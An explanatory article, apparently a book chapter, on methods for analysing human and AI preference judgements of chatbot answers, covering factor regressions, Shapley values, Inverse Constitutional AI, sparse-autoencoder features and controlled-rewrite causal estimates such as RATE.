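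### Units and types of prompt

The example used +1 and −1, but an analyst can also use the actual differences. The coefficients then depend on the units, so a small coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a small effect. If the coefficients are 0.002 per word and 0.5 per list, 250 extra words have the same effect as one extra list.

Go and colleagues put factors on one scale by standardising every score to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then subtracting one text's scores from the other's. Each coefficient gives the change in log-odds when one text is one standard deviation higher than the other on that factor. If lengths have a standard deviation of 150 words, a coefficient of 0.002 per word becomes 0.30 per standard deviation.

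A standardised coefficient depends on the texts as well as the judge. In a collection where lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words, the same judge, equally sensitive to each additional word, would have a coefficient of 0.10 instead of 0.30. A researcher who compared the two collections could wrongly conclude that length mattered three times as much to the first group of voters. The standard deviation can also include length differences between responses to different prompts, such as essays and trivia questions, which no judge compares.

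A single coefficient also assumes that the factor has the same effect for every type of prompt. An interaction term allows the effect to differ. Suppose the analyst adds a term equal to the length difference for coding prompts and zero for all others. If the main length coefficient is 0.5 and the interaction coefficient is −0.8, greater length hurts an answer on coding prompts (0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3) but helps it on other prompts (0.5). Without the interaction term, the regression would give one length coefficient between these two values, which would be wrong for both types of prompt.

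Li, Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each type of prompt because they had noticed that preferences varied a lot between types. This left less data for each estimate. Most types had about 400 pairs for 29 coefficients, or fewer than 14 pairs per coefficient. To make the estimates more stable, they fitted each regression ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and averaged the coefficients.

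Differences between types of conversation can also be smaller than they look. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses a Bayesian regression to estimate a coefficient for reasoning and nuance. The estimate is 1.04 over all conversations (95% credible interval 0.89 to 1.19) and 0.77 in unguided conversations alone (0.55 to 0.99). The intervals overlap slightly, and the first estimate also includes the unguided conversations.

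Factors can interact with each other as well as with the prompt. For example, extra length may help a correct answer but not a wrong one. Li, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their regressions assume independent effects and could miss such interactions. Testing all of them is rarely practical, since 29 factors form 406 pairs. Bower and Balzano allow the set of relevant features to vary from one comparison to the next. In one version, only the features on which two items differ most affect the choice. A judge who chose this way might ignore tone when one answer is three times as long as the other, but consider it when the lengths are similar.

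### How much the factors explain

A regression will produce coefficients even if its factors have little to do with the votes. Analysts can check for this by measuring held-out accuracy, the share of choices the regression predicts correctly in pairs set aside before fitting, and comparing it with the 50% expected from guessing.

The 23 features used by Sharma and colleagues predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the full text of the same data, which predicted about 72%. Li, Zhou and colleagues report about 80% for most of their judges but only 63% for LLaMA-2-7B, and suggest that this small model may have no consistent preference. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) report that a small number of interpretable features account for most of the signal in seven datasets.

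Even a perfect explanation would not predict every preference, because judges are inconsistent. In the worked example, the best possible prediction from length and accuracy is that the more accurate text will win, which is right 78.8% of the time. The remaining 21.2% might be due to chance or to a factor that nobody measured. Labellers in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so predicting 71% of preferences correctly on a similar task may be close to the best achievable result.

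But held-out accuracy is a poor test of individual coefficients. In the example, a model with accuracy as its only property predicts 78.8% of the choices, and adding length doesn't change that figure even though length has a real effect. The average penalty that developers use to train reward models is more sensitive, and falls from 0.517 to 0.514 when length is added.

When a fifth of the accuracy labels are wrong, the regression predicts that the longer text will win every pair, and its score falls to 69.6%. From that score, the analyst could tell that something was missing, but not whether the labels were wrong or the judge was erratic. When two factors always occur together, every division of credit between them makes the same predictions, so a high score can't show that the reported division is right.

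Held-out accuracy also depends on which collection the test pairs come from. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four collections and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons on general tasks. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82% accuracy, while the one trained on HH-RLHF reached 74%. They attribute part of the gap to a mismatch in subject matter, since HH-RLHF has more comparisons about safety. These models used numerical representations of the text instead of named factors, but the coefficients of a factor regression may also predict less well in a different collection.

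In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave ten language models four extra measurements of each HH-RLHF answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt. They also let these measurements interact with the model's representation of the text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, performance rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The four features were weak on their own, and Oprea and Bâra attribute influence to their interactions. All four can be calculated from the prompt and answer, which the models already had, so the gain reflects what the models had failed to extract from the text as much as what people care about.

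### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer another way to share credit. The analyst adds the factors one at a time, records how much each improves the result, and averages over every possible order. For n factors, the share of factor j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v is the result to be shared.

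In the worked example, let v be the percentage of choices predicted correctly. v is 50 with no factors, 69.6 with length, 78.8 with accuracy and 78.8 with both. If length is added first, it adds 19.6 points and accuracy adds 9.2. If accuracy is added first, it adds 28.8 points and length adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, length adds 9.8 points and accuracy adds 19.0, which sum to the full improvement of 28.8.

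Length gets 34% of the credit here, although it does not improve prediction once accuracy is known. The result would be different if v were the log-odds from the regression. For a pair in which the longer text is also more accurate, the log-odds are 1.40. With missing factors set to their average difference of zero, length gets 0.20 of that, or about 15%. Both calculations use the same rule, but the first divides predictive ability, which correlated factors have in common, while the second divides the log-odds given by the regression formula. A published Shapley value should therefore come with a statement of what was divided and how the analyst represented missing factors.

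Oprea and Bâra use SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, to examine what contributes to their reward models' scores, down to single words and word fragments. They conclude that the scores depend more on safety in context and supportive phrasing than on isolated keywords. Exact Shapley values soon become impractical to calculate as factors are added, because 29 factors have more than 500 million subsets, so programs normally approximate them. Averaging over orders also doesn't correct for bad labels. With the faulty accuracy labels from the example, length would again receive too much credit.

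Like regression coefficients, Shapley values don't show by themselves whether a factor caused the choice.

### When the votes don't fit the model

All these regressions, like the Bradley–Terry model, assume that each text has a single score for a given prompt and that only the difference between scores matters. Pukdee and colleagues examine what the fitted scores mean when these assumptions are false. They start from the actual probability that one answer beats another for a given prompt, without assuming what process produced it. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the usual fitting method finds scores that reproduce all these probabilities if such scores exist, and otherwise finds the scores whose predictions come closest.

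Closeness here means the smallest average KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a pair in which the true chance of a win is p and the fitted chance is q, it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The average gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data, so the same judge's preferences can produce different scores depending on which comparisons someone collected. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 70%. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If A and B are compared ten times as often as either is compared with C, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts 67% for A over B, close to the actual 70%, but only 41% for B over C and 41% for C over A, which are also 70% in reality.

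More data doesn't solve this problem. Pukdee and colleagues built two artificial sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, one that followed the Bradley–Terry model and one that didn't. With 131,072 comparisons, the estimated scores were close to the best-fitting ones in both sets. The average error in the predicted probabilities had fallen from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second.

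They also say the model is appropriate when the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt are drawn independently. Developers break this condition when they create a preferred answer by editing a rejected one, and the authors treat a strong violation as a warning that the model may not fit.

A factor regression also depends on the collection it is fitted to, and its scores are further restricted to weighted sums of the chosen factors. Suppose a judge prefers longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that. The coefficient for length would be positive in a collection of brief answers, negative in a collection of long ones, and could be zero in a mixture, though each would be the best linear fit to its collection.

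*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives evidence that real judges' choices do not always follow a single score. Seven open-weight language models repeatedly compared city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. Some of their choices formed cycles that no single scale could explain, even with random noise, and the cycles remained after controlling for the wording of the prompt and the order and labels of the options. A mixture of several Bradley–Terry models predicted held-out choices better than a single one. None of the tasks involved comparing two chatbot answers, so it is uncertain how large the problem is there.

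The same paper found that two models could look aligned on average while the separate orderings within them disagreed, or look misaligned on average while those orderings agreed. Pooling votes can hide a preference for length in a similar way. If half of the voters choose the longer text 70% of the time and the other half choose the shorter text 70% of the time, their length coefficients are 0.85 and −0.85, and a regression on all the votes gives a coefficient of zero.

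## Can the properties be discovered from the judgements themselves?

A regression can assign weights only to the properties an analyst has listed, so it can't reveal one that nobody thought of. In Community Alignment, a collection of preferences between answers written to reflect different values, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were preferred much less often than the alternatives. An analyst listing properties in advance would probably have left that one out.

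Researchers have therefore tried to discover the properties from the data. In one approach, a language model reads the judgements and proposes reasons for them. In another, a program finds recurring differences between the texts, and a language model describes them. The analyst only then checks which differences predict the judgements.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model judges texts by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction. They start with a judge's choices and look for a short constitution that would lead a language model to make the same choices. Their procedure has five steps:

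1. A language model reads one pair of texts at a time, along with the judge's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering program groups proposals with similar meanings, since the model often suggests the same principle in different words.
3. The program picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each of these principles to every pair, voting for the first text, the second text or "not relevant".
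5. The program discards principles that are wrong more often than right or relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

The ranking in the last step is the same as ranking by strength in Feedback Forensics. The 10% rule removes principles that are unlikely to generalise, but it also removes rare factors that may matter a lot when they occur.

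Findeis and colleagues test a constitution by giving it to a language model, asking the model to judge the pairs, and counting how often the model agrees with the original judge. They began with three artificial datasets of 30 pairs, each built from three known rules. Agreement was 87% for arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, 92% for conventional ones, such as preferring true answers to false ones, and 84% when the conventional rules were reversed. The model judged the same pairs that the principles came from, so these scores show that the method can recover simple rules but not that its principles work on new pairs.

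The test on human judgements used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. GPT-4o already agreed with most of these judgements without a constitution, so even a useless constitution could have scored well. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed all the choices, derived a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without the constitution and 66% with it. When they used 324 pairs to derive the constitution and 324 to test it, agreement was 34% without it and 61% with it.

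The constitution clearly changed the model's choices, but the 66% agreement rate is lower than the 73% that reversing GPT-4o's unaided answers would have given. Findeis and colleagues also suggest that a few contrary principles may be enough to make the model adopt an "opposite persona" and choose contrarily even in pairs that the principles don't cover. The agreement rate would then overstate how many of the choices the principles explain.

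Testing the principles is the most important part of the procedure. When Findeis and colleagues skipped steps 4 and 5 and chose principles at random, agreement on the reversed AlpacaEval data fell from 66% to 41%. A language model can generate a plausible reason for almost any choice, but many of those reasons don't hold for other pairs.

### Principles from Chatbot Arena and PRISM

Findeis and colleagues also derived constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, one with 9 votes and the other with 12. Each constitution helped GPT-4o match that user's votes but transferred poorly to the other user. Both users had too few votes to set any aside for testing, and a principle can easily fit so few votes by luck. A principle that picks at random would match at least 7 of 9 votes about 9% of the time, so about four or five out of 50 such principles would do that well.

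The PRISM experiment used a group of participants who liked the model Mistral 7B more than most people did. The constitutions were generated from 30 pairs in which someone from this group had preferred Mistral's answer, and they favoured concise answers. But because Mistral's answer won every pair, any property typical of its answers would have reconstructed the choices, whether or not the participants cared about it.

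Findeis and colleagues got firmer results from a larger study of single principles. They generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, selected those that suggested a bias, and tested them on 5,115 Chatbot Arena pairs, 7,490 PRISM pairs and all of AlpacaEval. The table shows how often each principle matched the human choice when it was relevant, with the share of relevant pairs in brackets. A figure below 50% means that people tended to choose the text the principle did not favour.

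| Select the response that… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 59% (11%) | 57% (11%) | 49% (31%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | too few pairs | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

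The last row shows that PRISM's participants leaned towards neutral answers, while Chatbot Arena's voters leaned against them. An analyst might not have looked for this difference.

### Sparse autoencoders

Movva and colleagues start with the texts and use the votes only at the end. An OpenAI model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, so answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. The researchers then subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. The result represents how the two answers differ, but a person can't interpret it directly.

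A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few reusable patterns. The version used here learns 32 patterns from each dataset and approximates every difference as a weighted sum of them:

difference ≈ z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + … + z₃₂p₃₂

Each p is a pattern of 1,536 numbers, and each z is the amount of that pattern in the pair. "Sparse" means that most of the z values are zero. During training, the network calculates all 32 values for each pair, keeps only the strongest and uses them to approximate the original difference. In a batch of 100 pairs, it would keep 400 of the 3,200 values, an average of four per pair. It then adjusts the patterns to reduce the error. Because it can use so few patterns at once, those that recur in many pairs reduce the error most.

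These patterns are the features. Suppose one feature corresponds to using lists and another to refusing a request. If a pair of answers has a value of 2 for lists, −1 for refusal and zero for everything else, the first answer uses lists more and the second is more of a refusal.

To put a feature into words, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then picks the answer that better fits the description in each of 300 other pairs. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these picks and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues discard descriptions whose correlation could easily be due to chance.

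The last step is a logistic regression of the votes on one feature at a time, controlling for the difference in word count. Movva and colleagues report each result as the change in predicted win rate when an answer has more of the feature. Because each regression includes only one feature, the same votes can be attributed to two features that overlap. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request is associated with a fall of 31 percentage points and cautious, noncommittal framing with a fall of 21, and some answers probably do both. To check for this, they put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into a joint regression, and 47 of the 50 were still statistically significant.

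### Measurable and expressed preferences

A dataset can reveal a preference only if the texts differ in the relevant way. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, the votes can't show whether people would have preferred a religious one. Movva and colleagues call the ways paired texts differ *measurable preferences*, and the features that predict the votes *expressed preferences*. A feature may fail to predict the votes because voters were indifferent to it or because the paired texts never differed in it.

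PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the properties that can be discovered depend on where the answers come from. Both gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model was willing to discuss the topic. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with "diverse values", and these differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A researcher who wanted to know whether people prefer luxury recommendations would learn little from PRISM, even if it contained many more votes.

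Developers can find out which preferences are measurable without collecting any votes, so they can check whether the answers vary in the right ways before paying people to compare them.

### Conflicts between datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, a collection of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data for the Tulu 3 models. They removed maths, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how much people value accuracy.

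Voters generally favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 mini label a common set of features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against it. Emphasising harms and negative consequences helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment.

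These conflicts may come from differences in the prompts and answers rather than in the groups' tastes. They still matter to developers, who often mix several preference datasets when training a model. If one dataset rewards jokes and another penalises them, the effects may cancel out, or the result may depend on how much of each dataset the developer included.

The sustainability result shows why an analyst should also read some of the pairs. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability was associated with a 34-point drop in win rate, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In the examples that Movva and colleagues print, sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the user's request. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer suggested renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons. The description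 of the feature was accurate, but annotators were probably objecting to its irrelevance. A reward model trained on these votes might still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

### Unsafe preferences and relabelling

The strongest preference in Chatbot Arena was against refusals. Three of the five features with the largest effects were potentially unsafe, including one for avoiding sexual descriptions, which was associated with a 14-point lower win rate. That effect remained when Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points.

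To see whether they could correct the problem, they swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest values for the refusal feature, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy on the other parts of the test did not change significantly.

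The experiment shows that developers can use a feature to find the particular votes behind a problem. Whether those votes were mistakes depends on the developer's policy. All four examples that Movva and colleagues print are requests for sexual, crude or macabre fiction, which some developers would allow and others would not.

The same 1,000 swaps also changed the model rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. These models are now old, but the size of the changes shows how much a ranking can depend on one kind of prompt.

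### Differences between individuals

Community Alignment records who cast each vote, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate coefficient for each annotator. Annotators differed most over the use of paragraphs instead of lists. This feature's average coefficient was −0.37, but individual coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. They estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, even though this was the least popular feature in the dataset overall.

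They then tested whether a model could learn this preference for each person. They fitted one set of coefficients for everyone, then adjusted only the paragraph coefficient for each person, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. Performance on the person's other conversations improved by at most 1.1%. The gain is small, but adjusting a single named feature lets a developer adapt the layout to each user without also training the model to repeat the user's political views.

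### Are the descriptions accurate?

On average, 20 of the 32 features in a dataset had a description that passed the fidelity test. Simpler ways of breaking down the embeddings produced far fewer. For example, principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, produced five.

The test is fairly easy to pass, though. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The average fidelity was 0.33, and a correlation of that size accounts for about 11% of the variation in a feature's values. Some of the variation would be left unexplained in any case, because the model's labels are only −1, 0 or 1 while the values are continuous. But a description such as "uses informal language" may still cover only part of what the feature responds to.

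Movva and colleagues also compared the features with the reasons annotators wrote for 5,000 of their choices. In 60.4% of cases, the reason mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The comparison ignored direction, so an annotator who praised an answer for discussing AI would count as matching the feature "does not discuss AI". The result supports the claim that the features pick out things people notice, but it doesn't show that the estimated effects are right.

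Three outside researchers rated 47 features that predicted votes, and found all of them clear and 41 helpful for understanding the data. But a clear description of preferences can still be wrong, and people can be poor judges of whether it is correct. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports evidence of this from an experiment in which people saw summaries of their own taste in films. In one version, participants clearly preferred summaries that took account of their feedback, although the feedback had not improved predictions of their choices.

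### Do the same features come back?

If the features reflect real patterns in the data, they should reappear when the analyst runs the program again from a different random starting point. Movva and colleagues did this with HH-RLHF and matched each feature with the most similar one from the second run. They report that the matches were generally close. For example, "asks for more details or clarification instead of giving substantive advice" was matched with "asks clarifying questions instead of directly providing substantive information".

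They support this with examples but don't report what share of features recurred. Some of the matches are loose. When they switched to another embedding model, the nearest match for a feature about withholding instructions for harmful or rude actions was one about brief answers without specific details. An analyst who saw only the second description would not have known the feature had anything to do with harm.

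The number of features is also partly the analyst's choice. In Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 patterns gave 24 distinct features with reliable descriptions, while one with 128 gave 72. Across the datasets, the larger autoencoder didn't predict the votes any better. The analyst can therefore describe the same preferences in broad or narrow terms, and can't tell from the votes which is better.

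Constitutions also vary between runs. On the original AlpacaEval data, principles favouring verbose or redundant answers appeared in three of six runs. Findeis and colleagues warn that quite different constitutions can reconstruct the same choices equally well, so a missing principle is not evidence that the data are free of that bias.

### Do they predict choices?

Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model they trained on the full text of the same data. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

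| Dataset | Reward model | Features | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. The figure for HH-RLHF is low, but the features that GPT-4 labelled for Sharma and colleagues predicted the helpfulness part of that dataset much better. Movva and colleagues used embeddings of the answers without the prompts. Letting the prompt and answer interact improved predictions for HH-RLHF, which suggests that some of the missing information is about how well an answer fits its question.

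These predictions use the features' numerical values rather than their descriptions. To compare the descriptions with the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, Movva and colleagues took ten of each from each of five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of the 50 descriptions significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. With both sets in the same regressions, the numbers fell to 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preferences for formatting and against refusals in Chatbot Arena, but it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF. The two methods seem to complement each other, since Movva and colleagues' method tends to find specific patterns and Inverse Constitutional AI tends to find broad principles.

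Features from inside a language model can also predict preferences. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a small reward model from 256 such features, training less than 1% as many parameters as an ordinary one requires. It outperformed most of the reward models they compared it with on tests of truthfulness and safety. They selected the features by how often each was active in preferred and rejected answers, so the features could predict preferences without anyone being able to describe them.

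Wojtowicz and colleagues name the dimensions before finding them in the embeddings. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. It then compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches those comparisons. The method needs human choices only at the end, to estimate how much one person cares about each dimension.

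In a test of this, about 450 people chose between responses to moral dilemmas and another 450 chose between films, each making 20 choices. For choices left out of the fitting, the named dimensions' predictions beat those of the same number of random directions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. For dilemmas, letting people confirm or remove the program's guesses about their preferences added another 4.5 points.

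The evidence is much weaker for chatbot answers. The 15 dimensions found in them, including conciseness, structure and clarity, accounted for only 6% of the variation between answers, about a seventh of what the best 15 directions could account for. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test these dimensions against people's choices.

### Which features does preference training use?

Sparse autoencoders can also break down the numbers inside a language model while it processes text. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used them to study what changes in a model when it learns from preferences. They trained a small add-on for two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and left the models unchanged. The add-on turned internal features up or down so that each model would favour the preferred answers in UltraFeedback.

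A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. Style features covered things like Markdown, lists and punctuation, and alignment features covered ethics, safety and honesty. Ferrao and colleagues then cancelled the add-on's changes to each group and measured the training loss, which is lower when the model favours the preferred answers more strongly.

| Training loss | Smaller model | Larger model |
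|---|---:|---:|
| Without the add-on | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the add-on | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features cancelled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features cancelled | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both cancelled | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Cancelling the style changes raised the loss more per feature than cancelling the alignment changes did, about 37 times as much in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one. In total, cancelling the style changes undid 58% of the improvement in the smaller model but only 21% in the larger, while cancelling the alignment changes undid 1% and 6%. In the larger model, cancelling both undid 45%, well over the 27% from adding the separate effects, so the two kinds of feature partly work together.

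This is evidence from an intervention, rather than a correlation, about what lowers the loss. But UltraFeedback's preferences come from AI systems, so the result doesn't show what people reward. The model was also only moderately reliable at sorting features, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.76 between its labels and human ones.

A bigger problem is that the add-on ruined the models' writing. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the add-on pushed style features to extremes because nothing in the training limited it. Ordinary preference training changes the whole model and usually leaves it able to write, so that kind of training may depend less on style. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a new add-on that could not change style features, the larger model's win rate recovered only to 5.6%. Its score on TruthfulQA,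 a test of truthfulness, rose from 62.1 to 62.8. The smaller model's score rose more, from 56.1 to 60.1, even though it was worse at favouring the preferred answers.

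## Does a property that predicts a choice also cause it?

Votes alone can't show whether length influenced a choice. Each answer has only one length, so nobody can see how the judge would have voted if the same answer had been longer or shorter.

### Confounders and mediators

Prompt difficulty can confound the effect of length, because hard prompts may draw answers that are both longer and better. If an analyst scores answers one at a time, long answers would then score higher even if length itself made no difference. Comparing two answers to the same prompt only partly solves this problem. A strong model and a weak one may write similar answers to an easy prompt, but on a hard prompt the strong model's answer may be both longer and better. Longer answers would then be preferred more often because length and preference both depend on the model's ability.

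A mediator is a step between the factor and the judgement. Adding 100 words to an answer about a medicine may let the answer cover side effects, and a reader may prefer the longer answer because it covers them. Length has then affected the choice, but only through the added information.

Suppose 100 extra words by themselves add 0.1 to the log-odds of a win, and also bring three more facts on average, each of which adds 0.2. The total effect of the extra words is 0.7, which gives a 67% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. Their direct effect, with the number of facts held fixed, is 0.1, which gives a 52% chance. A regression on length alone would give a coefficient of about 0.7, and adding the number of facts to the regression would reduce it to about 0.1. A developer deciding whether to ask a model for fuller answers needs the total effect, while one asking whether padding would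 win votes needs the direct effect.

The facts could also be a confounder. Knowledgeable models may include more facts and also happen to be wordy. Making a model wordier would then add no facts, and only the 0.1 would be an effect of length. The votes could be identical in both cases, so the analyst can't distinguish them with a regression. The analyst has to know how the texts were produced or run an experiment.

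### Varying one property at random

Social scientists have the same problem when they study how people choose between candidates or policies. One solution is conjoint analysis, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto set out in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). Respondents choose between two profiles, such as two applicants for immigration, and a computer draws the attributes of each profile at random. Applicants with a degree are then no more likely than others to speak good English, so the analyst can compare how often respondents choose applicants with and without a degree. This difference, called the average marginal component effect, is the average change in the chance of being chosen when one attribute changes.

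A coin toss could decide whether each chatbot answer in 1,000 pairs is long or short. If the long answers win 560 times and the short ones 440, out of about 1,000 of each, the average effect of length on the win rate is 12 percentage points. About half of the pairs contain two answers of the same length and can't show a preference for either length. In the other half, the long answer therefore wins about 62% of the time.

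The result is an average over the other properties in the experiment. If length helped prose by 12 points and hurt lists by 12, and half the answers were lists, the average effect would be zero.

A profile is a table whose cells the researcher can fill independently, but a chatbot's answer is continuous text, which nobody can lengthen without adding content, even if that content only repeats what is already there.

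### Controlled rewrites and RATE

The closest equivalent for texts is a controlled rewrite, a copy that differs from the original in one property and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Usually a language model writes the copy after being told, for example, to make the answer longer and change nothing else. But models change other things anyway. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever property they had told it to change. If the original answer has typos and the longer copy doesn't, the copy may score higher because of the corrected typos rather than its length.

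Their solution is to rewrite each answer twice. They want to estimate the average treatment effect, which for length is

effect = average of [score of the longer version − score of the shorter version]

where the two versions are the same in every other way. The procedure has five steps:

1. Label each answer in a collection as long or short.
2. Have a language model rewrite each answer to the opposite length and change nothing else, so that a short answer becomes long.
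3. Have the model rewrite the result back again, so that the long copy becomes short.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model and subtract the short one's score from the long one's. Ignore the original's score.
5. Average these differences over all the answers.

The rewriter has now removed the typos from both versions, so the effect of correcting them cancels out when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. Reber and colleagues also average the originally long and originally short answers separately, because a reward model may respond differently to lengthening and shortening. The method is fairly cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

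Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite estimate on a property that should make no difference, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and a reward model gave it −7.6. The first rewrite, which began with "Great", scored −5.6, and the second, which began with "It was great", also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the error from single rewrites grew, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

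The second rewrite can greatly change the estimated effect of length. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, with their scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The longer version scores 0.019 higher on average when one of the two versions is the original, but only 0.002 higher when both are rewrites. Rewriting seems to have tidied up the Reddit prose, and part of that improvement shows up as an effect of length when only one version is a rewrite.

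Eight answers are far too few for a firm estimate. In their full samples, Reber and colleagues compared RATE with the simplest method, which subtracts the average score of short answers from that of long ones. The simple method gave much larger effects for length with every reward model they tested. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One of the models was an attempt to remove a length bias from an earlier model. By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than the simple method suggested.

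RATE gives a correct estimate under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the property under study. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model that lengthens an answer may add facts, and one that shortens an answer has to leave something out, so these changes don't cancel. RATE therefore measures the combined effect of length and whatever content the chosen rewriter adds or removes.

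Some properties also don't suit every text. For example, when GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to sound negative, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read the rewrites to check for such cases, and they acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective.

### Answers with deliberate flaws

Researchers can also ask a model for answers with particular flaws. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer each of 40 general questions in 12 ways. The answers were correct, contained factual errors of varying seriousness, or imitated an English learner's spelling or grammar. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. Wu and Aji checked all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended flaws.

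Comparing every kind of answer with every other, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. The judges were 377 crowd workers, GPT-4, Claude-1 and 20 experts. The experts each had at least a master's degree and judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The table shows the Elo ratings of seven kinds of answer. Elo ratings are similar to Bradley–Terry strengths, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

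| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
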